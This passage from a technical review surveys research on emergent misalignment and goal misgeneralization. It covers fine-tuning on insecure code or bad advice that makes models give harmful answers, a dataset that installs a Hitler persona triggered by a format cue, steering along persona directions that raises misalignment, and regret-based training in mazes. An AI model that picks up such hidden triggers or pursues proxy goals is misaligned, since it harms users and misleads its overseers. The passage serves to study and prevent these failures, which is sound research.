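| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
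| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

The randomised levels in CoinRun ruled out the proxy goal. A helpful conversation about cooking rules out "be harmful everywhere", but it is consistent with "be harmful when the request looks like code". To rule out the second, the training data would need requests that look like code and have good answers. The last row of the table also weakens the original control, because the teaching dataset had seemed harmless only while the test questions did not mention teaching. (GPT-4o trained on the same data stayed at 0.3% even with the cue.)

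A later study by Betley and colleagues, on what they call weird generalization, produced a more specific side effect. Dubiński and colleagues describe one of its datasets, which has 90 harmless-looking personal questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. Each question asks for an unusual answer format, and the dataset mixes them with 3,000 ordinary examples that don't ask for it. GPT-4.1 trained on this mixture behaved normally until a prompt requested the unusual format, and then gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers. None of the 90 answers contains the name, so the model must have drawn on associations it learned before fine-tuning.

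Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training example, which gives an innocent explanation for the odd answers. This worked in nine of ten training runs when the test left the instruction out. When the test included it, the model claimed to be Hitler almost every time. In some runs, "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the persona, even though it means the opposite. A measure of similarity based on shared words would predict this better than one based on meaning, so the representation view must allow for representations that respond strongly to wording.

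Some of this spread is common to many models. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) constructed datasets of this kind by searching for effects on one small model, then fine-tuned five other models on each dataset. The side effect appeared in all five models for 72% of the datasets. This share was 84% for datasets whose side effects an auditor correctly picked from a list, and 53% for datasets that no auditor got right. So the side effects that are hardest to foresee also depend more on the particular model.

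### Holding a direction out of training

Correlations between distance and behaviour don't show that the representation causes the spread. A stronger test keeps the fine-tuning data fixed and changes only what the model can represent while it learns. Nadaf ran such a test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers with 5,120 activations per token in each. To find the relevant directions, he had the model read the same answer twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after the speaker was described as cautious. The difference in activations therefore reflects the description of the speaker. He did this in four subject areas and kept a few directions that the four had in common.

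During fine-tuning on bad advice, he removed the part of the activations that lay along these directions. If the columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions, this means replacing the activation vector h with h − BBᵀh each time the model processes text. None of the model's answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the removal. Removing the same number of random directions instead left the rate at 27.5%.

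Nadaf fixed the directions before fine-tuning, which answers the objection that researchers find such directions only by looking at the finished model. That objection does apply to some other work. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe choosing features by comparing a model before and after a harmful fine-tune. (A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at a time.)

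The removal also eliminated the behavior the model was supposed to learn, as its score for giving bad advice in the training domain fell from 0.902 to 0. To show that the representation controls extrapolation, we would want two models that behave alike on the training data and differently elsewhere, but these two already differ on the training data. Nadaf adds that the score used the same scale as the main result, so an intervention that made all answers more aligned would lower it automatically. The random control matched the number of directions but not how much of the activation they normally carry. Removing the directions from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

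The removed directions also overlapped with a direction associated with the model's role as an assistant, so removing them might have damaged something more general. Nadaf repeated the experiment without the overlapping part, and the misalignment still disappeared. But a related intervention, which stopped fine-tuning from changing the weights along a similar set of directions, sharply reduced the model's ability to portray a competent villain on request, which suggests that such edits can affect more than the trait they target.

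A researcher can instead add the unwanted direction during training and stop adding it afterwards. Suppose that fitting the harmful examples requires an activation of 5 along that direction. If the researcher adds 5, the weights have nothing to learn, and the trait goes away when the researcher stops. If the researcher subtracts 3, the weights have to learn 8. Drake and Eberstadt, whose experiment Nadaf describes, found that subtracting a persona direction while fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, though they ran each condition only once.

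*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering with a persona direction during fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment by about 95% on average. Mixing in safety examples did about as well, and a version with carefully selected examples still let the model learn the narrow behaviour. This version comes closer to holding training behaviour fixed, but it changes the data. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) applied the steering method to sycophancy and hallucination in three models and found that it also changed how the models refused requests, by an amount that depended on the trait.

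### Narrow and general solutions

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or about everything, and either would fit the data. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, according to measures of efficiency and stability.

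The minimum-norm formula shows why this might happen. Suppose φ describes a request by two numbers, one for medicine and one for advice in general, and represents advice three times as strongly. A medical question is then (1, 3) and a question about money is (0, 3). The shortest weight vector that gives the medical question a harm score of 1 is (0.1, 0.3), with length 0.32, and it gives the money question a score of 0.9. A narrow solution has to score 1 on the medical question and 0 on the money question, which requires the weights (1, 0), with length 1, about three times as long. If efficiency means reaching a low loss with a small change in the weights, this is the expected result.

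Stability is harder to derive. In this linear example, both weight vectors fit the medical question exactly, so adding the same small random change to either one increases the error on that question by the same amount. The narrow solution is less stable only if the random changes grow with the weights, or if the real network behaves in ways that a linear head does not.

The two solutions were compared after both had been trained, so the comparison supports the account but isn't a forecast. A forecast would require measuring how strongly the original model represents the shared feature before fine-tuning, then working out how far harm will spread. Nadaf's measurements do part of this. The directions he found in four subject areas overlapped by 0.513, while random directions would overlap by less than 0.001. He also computed the first update of fine-tuning and checked whether it raised the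 probability of harmful answers to unrelated questions. This predicted how individual questions would shift over the next 375 steps, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. But harmless chat data pushed in the same direction slightly more than insecure code did, so the first update mostly showed which questions were easy to shift. And in the answers the models wrote, the teaching version of the code caused at least as much misalignment as the original (4.5% to 8.0%, against 1.8% to 5.2%).

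Nadaf also tested whether harm spreads easily because the original loss is flat along the persona directions, so that moving along them barely raises it. But the loss was about seven times as curved along those directions as along random ones. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule, and found none that behaved clearly better elsewhere at a similar or lower training loss. This is consistent with a strong preference for the general solution, although they tried only a few schedules on one model and dataset.

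Researchers who study simplicity have a more ambitious version of this account. Musat (2026) shows in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that, for one idealised kind of transformer, the smallest weight norm that computes a function is asymptotically equivalent to the length of the shortest program for it. "Give bad advice" is plausibly a shorter program than "give bad advice about medicine only". But the theorem concerns the weights of the whole network, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a great deal. A behaviour that takes a long program to describe from scratch may require only a small change to that model.

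The general direction is also less universal than early work suggested. A 2025 study found that models misaligned by different datasets shared nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets in a similar conversational format, with cosine similarities of about 0.8, but found a similarity of −0.04 between bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model increased it to 15.28%. Nadaf's similarity of 0.90 between three fine-tuned models doesn't contradict this, because all three were trained on advice.

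### Steering along a direction

Activation steering adds a multiple of a fixed direction v to a language model's activations while it writes, so h becomes h + αv. As α grows, the activations move along a straight line in representation space, and their direction approaches that of v. Steering is the one common experiment on language models that literally does what the far-field theorems describe.

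Nadaf steered the 14-billion-parameter model along the persona directions without fine-tuning it. At five increasing strengths, 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of answers were misaligned, while at least 98% stayed coherent. At the strongest of these, the model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned model on seven of the eight original questions. A random vector of the same length had no such effect. At the next strength, 87% of the coherent answers were misaligned, but so few answers were coherent that the overall rate of misaligned answers fell.

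The far-field argument, restated for activations instead of pixels, predicts that breakdown but not the strength at which it begins. Many language models rescale activations to a standard length before each layer processes them. As the strength α grows, (h + αv)/‖h + αv‖ approaches v/‖v‖, which doesn't depend on h. The layers then receive nearly the same vector whatever the prompt was, and the model can no longer answer the question, the same loss of competence as in the far-field limit for pixels. The change in conduct happens at moderate strengths, where the prompt still has an influence, and the limit doesn't describe that range.

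Other groups found similar control with single features. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered such features in four open-weight models and raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62%. Steering the same kinds of feature the other way returned misaligned models to near their original rates. When they searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text that activated the harmful features, they found stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature that is associated with the ordinary assistant persona and had weakened in misaligned models. Strengthening this feature brought their misalignment score below 1%.

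### Whether the answers reveal a goal

All of these experiments measure what a model writes, mostly in reply to a single question. Goal misgeneralization concerns behaviour over whole episodes, and Brown and Young could check whether each maze agent's many choices were consistent with one another. A model that praises a dictator in one answer out of five may have a harmful goal, or it may have learned to imitate a certain kind of writing some of the time. To tell which, researchers would need to give it tasks in which harm takes several steps and some effort, and check whether its choices are consistent.

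The measurements are also fragile. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the rate of misalignment changed substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, and didn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Li and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.60 between their judge model and a human. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With lengths matched, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

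Li and colleagues give another reason to doubt that fine-tuning installs a general evil character. When they instructed unmodified models to be evil, the harm had no consistent relation to distance from the fine-tuning data, with an average correlation of −0.08. In fine-tuned models, the harm was concentrated near that data. This doesn't rule out a goal, because a goal can depend on context, but it makes "the model wants to cause harm" a poor summary. A description such as "gives harmful answers to requests like those in training" predicts more of what the models did without assuming a goal.

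### Simplicity, competence and values

Some alignment researchers argue that even if training prefers solutions that are simple in the model's own representation, it won't prefer good values as much as good reasoning. General competence lowers almost any loss, so training teaches it even when the data contain errors. A competent agent can also learn from its failures: if it handles dates wrongly, its program fails, and it has a reason to find the mistake whatever its goal. By contrast, the values that designers intend lower the loss only to the extent that the scores match them. If human raters sometimes prefer flattery to candour, the solution that fits best includes some flattery. An agent that likes to flatter gets no similar correction, because it judges the results by the values it already has.

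Emergent misalignment fits part of this argument. Nadaf's misaligned models averaged 85.9 out of 100 for coherence, so they could mostly still answer even though their conduct changed. Their competence suffered somewhat, since the same models scored 96.3 when he held the persona directions out of training.

One reply is that fine-tuning doesn't have to build good values from nothing. The original model already represents a helpful assistant, as OpenAI's single feature suggests, and training could select that character as easily as a villain. Good conduct would then generalize as harm does. This seems plausible for ordinary questions, where a small share of helpful chat was enough to keep the models of Dubiński and colleagues aligned. But that alignment did not extend to prompts that looked like code, and a character learned from web text needn't match what the designers had in mind. Another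 reply is that an agent might want to have the values its designers intended, and would then treat any mismatch as an error to correct. But that desire would have to come from training on the same imperfect scores.

The argument also uses "simple" as if it had one meaning for every network. In the minimum-norm formula, a solution has a small norm if φ represents the relevant feature strongly, whether that feature is a skill, a virtue or a vice. On that account, whether training favours competence over intended values depends on which features earlier training made prominent in φ, so a general appeal to simplicity can't settle it.

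## Results stated over environments instead of coordinates

Whether training favours a proxy goal seems to depend on which features are prominent in φ, and we usually don't know that before training. Some theorems avoid this problem by leaving out the network's inputs. They treat a shift as a change in the situations the agent meets, so it makes no difference whether moving a coin changes 96 pixel values or all 12,288.

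### Levels that tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two theorems of this kind in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They treat an environment as a set of levels, such as all the mazes a generator could produce. A policy's return in a level is its expected discounted reward there, and its regret is how far that return falls below the best return any policy could get in that level.

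They then compare the intended goal with a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so training there never discourages pursuit of the proxy. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a return on the intended goal more than C below the best possible. Distinguishing levels have probability α in training and a larger probability β in deployment. Goal misgeneralization is most concerning when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

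For example, suppose a game has 1,000 equally likely training levels. The coin is at the end in 990 of them and somewhere else in the other 10. Reaching the coin earns 1 and missing it earns 0. An agent that seeks the coin averages 1. An agent that runs to the end, and always misses a misplaced coin, averages 0.99. Real training doesn't find the exact optimum, so suppose it may produce any policy within 0.02 of the best average, which includes both agents. If 90% of the deployment levels have misplaced coins, the runner's average falls to 0.1.

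Theorem 1 generalises this example to any environment with returns between 0 and 1. Suppose training accepts any policy within ε of the best average return, and α is at most ε. Then at least one acceptable policy is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best possible return on the intended goal. To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues construct a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is 0, then α ≤ ε holds even when ε is 0, so even perfect optimisation wouldn't rule out this policy. Aguilar and colleagues' limit on telling two functions apart leads to the same conclusion when the functions agree on all the training data.

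Theorem 2 replaces the average with the worst case. An adversary chooses the levels that give the policy the most regret, and training accepts any policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret. In the example, the adversary would give the runner only levels with misplaced coins, for a regret of 1. With ε = 0.02, training would have to reject the runner, and also an agent that reaches the coin in 999 of 1,000 levels, although that agent's average return is 0.999.

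The proof of Theorem 2 assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in. A single policy can then be optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. An acceptable policy therefore has regret at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the deployment mixture. Conversely, this kind of training accepts any policy that is within ε of optimal on every mixture.

The proxy goal doesn't appear in this proof, so designers don't have to guess which proxy an agent might learn. The theorem rules out every kind of poor performance on the given set of levels, including incompetence. But the guarantee weakens if the agent can't see what distinguishes two levels, because no policy can have zero regret in both if they look identical and require different moves.

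The adversary has to maximise regret, because one that minimised return would choose unsolvable levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried minimising return in mazes where the agent has to find cheese, in most settings the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the levels the adversary stored. The trained agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

### Mazes with rare counterexamples

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used PPO to train mouse agents in three kinds of maze, each on a 13 × 13 grid. The table's last column gives the rough share of distinguishing levels that agents needed to follow the intended goal when training sampled levels at random from a fixed mixture.

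| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese away from the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

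With smaller shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels but pursued the proxy in distinguishing ones. So the 2% share that was enough in CoinRun would have been too small in two of these mazes.

Two other training methods approximate the adversary. The first stores the levels where the current agent seems to have the most regret and trains on them repeatedly. The second, ACCEL, also makes random edits to the stored levels. Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes this calculation as intractable in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested two versions of each method. One estimated the best return in a level as the highest the agent had achieved there, and the other calculated it by solving the maze.

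In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods produced agents that sought the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three mazes at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

The other combinations failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough. The first method can only replay levels that random sampling has already produced, and the edits in the main experiments never moved the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed ACCEL to move the cheese anywhere, it prevented goal misgeneralization even when the original mixture had no distinguishing levels.

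In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random sampling. The estimate of the best return was probably too low, because an agent rarely gets a high return by chance when there are only three chests. The agent would then appear to have little regret in the levels it most needed.

Even the better agents were not optimal in every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one trained agent from each setting with the cheese in 122 different positions in the same maze. Some agents failed to collect the cheese in certain positions.

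Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents trained with random sampling gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce ε. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, 1.5 billion steps of random sampling still prevented less misgeneralization than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

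### What an agent with low regret must know

Theorem 2 concerns what a low-regret agent does, while Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a result about what such an agent must have learned. They describe an environment as a causal model, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and on some of the variables. A shift is an intervention that changes a variable by a fixed rule, such as moving an object, or a random mixture of such interventions.

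If we know the agent's optimal policy under every such mixture, we can almost always reconstruct the causal model of all the variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly. If the agent isn't optimal but its regret never exceeds δ, we can reconstruct an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

Suppose an agent goes left or right and earns 1 if it picks the side with the coin. The coin is on the right with unknown probability p. We tell the agent that we will force the coin to the left with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The coin is then on the right with probability (1 − q)p, so as q rises, an optimal agent switches from right to left when (1 − q)p = ½. If we see it switch at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.8. If we only know that the agent's regret is below 0.05, it may switch slightly too early or too late, and p could be anywhere from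 0.76 to 0.84.

Richens and Everitt's theorems require several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine its utility. This excludes mazes, where each move changes the agent's position. Richens and Everitt expect that the results extend to such tasks.
- Some shift changes the optimal decision.
- The variables include all common causes, though the agent needn't observe them.
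- We know the utility function and can query the agent under a large set of shifts.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so whatever it must know in this case it must also know when it has to work out the shift for itself.

"Almost always" excludes finely tuned environments, for example one where a variable changes only the spread of the utility and not its average.

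The theorems don't determine what the agent pursues. An agent whose goal is to avoid the coin needs the same p = 0.8, and it switches sides at the same q, in the opposite direction. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the optimal policy for any utility defined on its variables. Such a model is therefore equally useful for the intended goal and for a proxy.

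The low-regret condition also excludes goal misgeneralization. An agent that runs past the coin has high regret for the intended goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it with that utility. It may have low regret for the proxy, but then the theorem covers only the variables that affect the proxy. Reaching the end of a CoinRun level doesn't depend on where the coin is, so an agent with that goal doesn't need to represent the coin. This fits the finding by Trinh and colleagues that their CoinRun agent's late activations didn't seem to capture the coin, although CoinRun itself violates the first assumption.

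The theorem also shows that some training data can't be enough to guarantee low regret under every shift. In classification, for example, that guarantee requires knowing whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. Without further assumptions, an algorithm generally can't learn this just from data on how often features and labels occur together.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) extends these results from changes in the environment to changes in the task, and its world models describe how each action changes the state. It includes a proof that an optimal myopic agent, which considers only the immediate result of an action, doesn't need such a model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) adds theorems on robust decisions under uncertainty. Both papers' results are about what an agent knows, so they can't replace Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorems for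 predicting which goal it pursues.

### Two candidate rewards from unlabelled levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the designers can reward the agent correctly in distinguishing levels. In a 2023 study, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues tried to train a *CoinRun* agent without those rewards, and it went back for a coin that the standard agent ignored. Their algorithm, ACE, looks for more than one explanation of the rewards seen in training.

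After its normal training, the agent explored 50 test levels, mostly moving right, and recorded the first 50 steps in each. ACE compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

In one version, a "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two candidate rewards. In the other, a person looked at one typical image for each candidate and chose the right one, which gave the agent a single bit of information. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps in the test environment on its own estimate of that reward. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

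| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule that keeps moving right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, prudent | 65.42% |
| ACE, with one choice by a person | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than four-fold improvement because it is 16.20 points above the fixed rule, while the standard agent is only 3.63 points above it. That ratio depends heavily on the baseline. With the same scores, it would be about 2.4 if a coin-ignoring agent could get the coin in 50% of levels, and about 12 if it could get 58%. Langosco and colleagues had used a different baseline, which measured accidental contact with an invisible coin. Armstrong and colleagues report that one of the earlier study's authors confirmed the difference and considered the new scoring method reasonable. The 12.57-point improvement over the standard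 agent doesn't depend on the baseline.

Armstrong works for Aligned AI Limited, which has a commercial interest in the claim that ACE could scale to "a full solution of goal misgeneralisation", though the evidence for that claim comes from one game. ACE is proprietary, so the paper doesn't give outsiders enough detail to reproduce it. The paper also gives no score for an agent trained with real rewards on randomly placed coins, so we can't tell how many of the remaining 28% of levels failed because of a wrong goal and how many because of monsters and lava.

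The idea doesn't depend on ACE, however. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains classifiers to disagree on unlabelled data from the new setting, then picks one. It covers the case where a misleading feature predicts every training label, so classifiers based on that feature have no training error. This is the same situation as α = 0 in Theorem 1. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) defines a spurious ratio, the share of examples on which the misleading rule gives the right answer. A ratio of 1 means that no training example can distinguish the misleading rule from the intended one.

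Unlabelled levels still leave the designer some work. The 50 exploration levels included coins in unusual places, and a person still had to know which candidate was right. The prudent agent avoided that choice by getting the coin and reaching the end, which is possible only because the two goals are compatible. In the yellow-line maze, the agent can reach the gem or the red line, but averaging the two rewards doesn't determine which it should prefer.

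### What the designer has to supply

The theorems avoid coordinates, but the difficulty moves to choosing the set of levels. Theorem 2 covers every mixture of levels in that set and nothing else. Choosing the right levels is easy in CoinRun, because the coin's position is a setting in a program. It is harder for a language model that could have learned either "be honest" or "be honest when someone will check". The designers would have to recognize that unchecked situations matter, which is much of the problem, then build a generator that produces convincing ones and score the answers correctly in each.

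The adversary can find only variations that the generator allows, so it helps when the generator covers the relevant variation but the designer hasn't noticed it. For example, it can find a misplaced coin among 100,000 ordinary levels even if nobody has thought of "run to the right" as a possible proxy.

Training also has to find a solution close to the optimum. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states a similar guarantee, that the agent can solve every solvable level if it and the level designer reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an imperfect adversary weakens their bound only in proportion to its error. But the Keys and Chests result suggests that this error can be large when the agent has never seen a good return.

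Finally, these results don't include the network. Theorem 1 guarantees that some acceptable policy follows the proxy, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that this is possible and don't model what a network tends to learn. Another acceptable policy follows the intended goal, and when α is small, we can't use the theorem to predict which of the two training will produce.

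### Which goal, when the levels leave it open

One of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments suggests that results about raw inputs could help with this choice. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent sees the maze as a stack of grids of zeros and ones. One grid marks the cheese. In the main experiments, the researchers marked the dish with six identical grids to encourage the proxy. With only one dish grid, all the methods were fairly robust, even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding dish grids made random sampling much more likely to produce agents that went for the dish.

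The minimum-norm formula predicts this direction before training. If the features are the values in the goal's cell and D grids mark the dish, a cell with cheese on a dish is a vector of D + 1 ones. The minimum-norm linear head that scores this cell 1 gives each feature a weight of 1/(D + 1), so cheese alone scores 1/(D + 1) and a dish alone D/(D + 1). With one dish grid, both score ½, but with six, the cheese scores 0.14 and the dish 0.86.

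Raw coordinates predict the proxy here because each type of object has its own coordinates. In a picture, the same calculation would need the strength of "cheese" and "dish" in φ. The real agents were also convolutional networks trained by PPO, so the formula gives a direction but not a rate. Brown and Young's fitted similarities serve the same purpose in their mazes, but fitting them required training agents first.

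The formula doesn't help in Cheese in the Corner, where no grid marks the corner and the proxy is a place. An agent can get there by moving up and left without using the cheese, so we need to explain why a network would learn that policy more easily. Work on classifiers suggests that networks tend to use simple features. In *Agree to Disagree* (2022), classifiers trained in the ordinary way on perfectly correlated features used only the simplest one. We need a measure of simplicity before we can use this to predict which policy an agent will learn.

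Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, propose one for agents. They study an idealised learner that spreads its belief over all settings of the network's parameters and favours low regret. After n episodes, the learner prefers the region of parameters with the smallest value of

nG + λ log n,

where G is the regret there and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures the complexity of the policy. A simpler policy has a smaller λ, roughly because regret stays low over a larger volume of nearby parameters. If a proxy policy has a regret that is δG higher and a complexity that is δλ lower, the learner prefers it until n/log n reaches δλ/δG.

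We can combine this with the share of distinguishing levels, α. Suppose the proxy policy has a regret of 0.5 in those levels and none elsewhere, so δG = 0.5α, and δλ is 30. The learner then switches to the intended goal after about 5,100 episodes if 10% of levels are distinguishing, after about 67,000 if 1% are, and never if none are. Theorem 1 allows the proxy when α is small, and this account adds a reason for the learner to choose it.

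Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction in a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. In the run they describe, the cheese was in the corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random position in the rest. The agent did pursue the corner first, moving up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese was. It then learned to pass through the cheese on the way to the corner when it could, and finally went directly to the cheese. The estimated λ rose sharply at the transitions, while regret fell.

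The formula cannot yet predict which proxy a new agent will learn. Elliott and colleagues leave open the exact relation between their idealised learner and gradient descent, and the formula needs an extra condition at solutions that are not optimal overall. They also estimate λ from networks during training. Predicting a proxy beforehand would require calculating λ for each candidate policy from the architecture and the inputs. A theorem about raw inputs could help with this, since the number of grids that mark a dish should affect how complex a dish-seeking policy is for a given network.

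To make a prediction, the designer would first use the levels to find the goals that training doesn't rule out, then use a theory of the network to rank them. In Cheese on a Dish, both steps are possible today, at least roughly. In CoinRun, the levels leave both the coin and the end of the level as candidates, but ranking them requires knowing how easily the network detects a coin compared with how easily it learns to keep moving right.
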